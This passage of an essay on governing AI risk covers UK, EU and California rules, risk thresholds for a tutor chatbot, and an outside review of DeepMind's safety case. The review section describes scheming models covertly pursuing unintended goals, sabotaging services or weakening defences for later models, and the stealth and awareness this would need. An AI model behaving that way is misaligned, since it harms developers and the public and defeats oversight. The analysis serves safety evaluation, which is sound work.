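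British MPs think companies shouldn't set these limits. On 18 November 2026, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* identified ten gaps in the United Kingdom's protection against AI risks, beginning with the lack of defined harms and risk thresholds. Under the remedy summarised in the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, ministers, who answer to Parliament, would decide which risks society should accept. The AI Security Institute, the government's testing body, would supply the technical evidence, and a separate regulator would enforce the limits.

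If ministers set the limit, it would be clear whom to hold responsible for it, but they would still find it hard to choose one. In 1983, American officials failed to agree on how improbable an environmental disaster had to be before agencies could ignore it. Ministers might do better to start with severity, because a number of deaths is at least easy to understand.

### Testing against the limit

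A provider of a high-risk system must test it before putting it on the market, using measures and "probabilistic thresholds" that the provider has defined in advance. This stops the provider from lowering the standard after seeing a disappointing result.

The company might require that the tutor fail to mention a helpline in no more than one in 1,000 simulated conversations about suicide. By the rule of three, showing this with 95% confidence would take about 3,000 such conversations without a failure. The conversations would also have to resemble those of real pupils, including the hints that a filter tends to miss.

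Stelling and colleagues recommend linking each measure of danger to a measure of protection. Suppose the company will accept one harmful reply per 100,000 conversations about suicide. If tests show that the chatbot produces one in 1,000, a separate filter must catch 99% of them, because

1/1,000 × 1/100 = 1/100,000

The sum works only if the filter doesn't miss the same subtle hints as the chatbot.

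Some companies set thresholds in advance but keep them private, as OpenAI did for the gpt-oss tests.

### How outsiders reviewed a DeepMind safety case

The external reviewers examined DeepMind's published safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. DeepMind argued that the model couldn't cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that its developers didn't intend. It reasoned that a scheming model would need both the stealth of a highly skilled human and a basic awareness of its own situation to do such harm, and it used tests to argue that Gemini didn't have both.

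The six reviewers each spent about one day a week on the review for three months. They began by reading the safety case separately and noting their concerns. They then modelled the system, brainstormed ways it could cause severe harm, and worked out four of these in detail. Finally, they searched for evidence against DeepMind's assumptions and developed the three most promising counterarguments.

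In some of the pathways, a model does the harm directly, for example by disrupting Google's services or attacking critical infrastructure. In others, a model only weakens the company's defences, and a later model exploits the weakness. The first model doesn't have to be scheming, because staff who rely too heavily on AI may gradually stop checking its work.

The reviewers then asked whether each pathway needed the two abilities DeepMind's argument depended on. DeepMind had assumed that people under ordinary workplace oversight can't cause severe harm, so an AI under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth to do so. The reviewers found two accidents that cast doubt on this. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital released faulty code that sent more than four million orders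 to the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. Neither accident required stealth; access to an important system and a failure of the usual checks were enough.

The CrowdStrike accident is a better counterexample than Knight Capital because it caused an estimated $2 billion or more in losses in the United Kingdom alone, while Knight Capital's loss was below the reviewers' $1 billion threshold. Both were mistakes, so they show that one bad change can get past ordinary oversight, but not how often a model could do the same deliberately.

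The reviewers couldn't tell whether DeepMind meant its argument to cover mistakes. They also didn't know whether "internal deployment" meant use by a few research teams or by all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees. The scale of deployment affects how strong the evidence needs to be. The reviewers judged the strength needed from the severity of the harm, the exposure to it and how easily people could control it, and concluded that the system might need very strong evidence.

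The reviewers had little contact with DeepMind and worked mainly from published documents. DeepMind may have had answers that it didn't publish, and they couldn't establish whether the safety case had influenced the release of Gemini 2.5 Pro. Their review shows that outsiders can find missing pathways in about four person-months, but not that DeepMind made the wrong decision.

They recommend that other reviewers ask the developer for:

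- a definition of the harm
- a description of the system and where people will use it
- the developer's own analysis of hazards
- the decision that the safety case is meant to support
- how long the argument remains valid, and why

Reviewers should also draw their own pathways and investigate every important difference from the developer's. For the tutor, an outside reviewer could draw these pathways before reading the company's analysis, so that the company's choice of scenarios doesn't limit the reviewer's.

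### Deciding whether to release

The companies still make most release decisions themselves. SB 53 requires a developer to publish and follow its framework, but the state doesn't approve models before release. Fines can reach $1 million per violation, though Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what would violate a framework. A framework that says only that the company "may consider" a pause would be hard to violate.

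Stelling and colleagues found that many frameworks don't make clear who has the final say, and that several companies measure risk partly against what competitors are doing. If each company relaxes its safeguards because another has done so, the whole industry can become less safe without anyone breaking a rule. Anthropic had promised to hold back more capable models until adequate safeguards were ready, whatever its rivals did, but its February 2026 framework dropped that promise. The company argued that pausing would achieve little if less careful developers carried on.

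The British committee wants developers of high-risk systems to submit safety assessments to independent scrutiny before release. According to the Society for Computers & Law, developers would have to support their safety claims with evidence and give evaluators meaningful access to their models. Because developers would have to show that a system is safe enough, a record without complaints could count as evidence but couldn't replace the assessment. The regulator could delay or prohibit a release, or suspend a service whose risks nobody can control. The committee wants a bill in the next parliamentary session.

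The British government normally replies to such reports within two months. Before any formal reply, Prime Minister Andy Burnham took questions on 30 November from MPs including Liam Byrne, who chairs the committee and published the transcript (Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). Burnham set out four principles: human control, transparency about risks and incidents, independent verification, and AI as a force for good. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, the AI Security Institute will publish details of new international standards for discussion. The principles overlap with the committee's proposals on independent checks, but they don't define unacceptable harm or commit the government to requiring safety evidence before release.

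### Reopening the decision

Feakins and colleagues explain that in established safety engineering, a safety case begins during development and remains in use until the system is retired. If nobody updates it, it can become "paper safety", a document that serves to approve a decision but doesn't make anything safer.

The AI Act requires continuous risk management for high-risk systems, with regular reviews and data from actual use. Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* notes that providers still need a monitoring plan after the 2026 amendments, but the Commission will now publish guidance and a template by September 2027 instead of making one format compulsory. Signatories to the code of practice must update their assessment of a model when they have reason to think its justification no longer holds. In California, large developers must review their frameworks every year and explain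 any material change within 30 days.

Such explanations are useful because companies sometimes weaken their commitments. Stelling and colleagues found revisions that made promises weaker or vaguer without clear justification. A company may have good reasons, such as new evidence that a test doesn't work, but outsiders can't tell these from commercial pressure unless the company states them.

The DeepMind reviewers also saw a problem with DeepMind's assumption that if a model stays below an alert threshold, the models it develops before the next regular test will too. Some abilities that could undermine the safety case, such as a model's awareness of its situation, also make the model more useful, so the developer has reason to improve them. The reviewers wanted the safety case to state which observed behaviour would invalidate it.

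The British committee would require a new assessment after any material change in a system's capabilities, safeguards or use. The tutor's maker could adopt the same rule now and reassess the tutor when it replaces the underlying model, changes the filter or starts selling to primary schools. The company should also reopen its decision after a near miss, because the first complaint might come only after someone has been injured.

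### Common harms and useful products

Critics object that focusing on catastrophes leaves too little attention for ordinary harms and keeps useful products off the market. In 2024 a House of Lords committee argued that a narrow focus on safety could leave Britain behind in AI. Tech Monitor reported that its chair, Baroness Stowell, accepted the need to address risks but told the government to be "proportionate and practical".

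The rules for advanced models partly support the complaint about ordinary harms. The sexualised images that dominate recorded AI incidents involving children wouldn't meet SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, however many children they affected. But lawmakers can address both catastrophic and ordinary harms. The amendments that postponed the EU's high-risk duties also banned AI systems that make intimate images of identifiable people without their consent.

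Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* (2026) criticises predictions of AI catastrophe. Its writers have spent much of their careers disputing apocalyptic claims about the environment, but they still think AI poses real dangers. They want people to examine the actual pathways to disaster and the assumptions behind the probability estimates, and they expect sensible measures to be less sweeping than either side supposes. This is a good argument against vague warnings, but a careful scenario answers it by giving critics specific steps to dispute.

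The worry about blocking useful products is stronger for small companies. Four person-months of outside review would be trivial for Google but might bankrupt the tutor's maker. The usual reply is to make the review proportionate to the possible harm. Teichmann counts proportionality and precaution among the principles that shape the AI Act, and the amended Act gives smaller companies simpler paperwork and lower penalties. In September 2026, another British parliamentary committee recommended stricter duties for riskier systems without unjustified burdens on business, according to Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI*.

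Proportionate review works only if someone classifies the product correctly at the start. That judgement should depend on harm potential, since nobody has yet estimated the probability of harm. A spelling checker might need an hour of review. The tutor needs considerably more, but the analyses of an image generator described earlier suggest that a small company could manage it.

The response can also be proportionate. Because the tutor's danger comes mainly from personal conversations, the company doesn't have to withhold the whole product while it investigates them. It could release a version that reliably keeps to schoolwork, and add open-ended conversation only after the tutor passes tests of how it responds to pupils in distress. Pupils would still get help with quadratic equations in the meantime, though some who would have confided in the tutor would have to find someone else to talk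 to.
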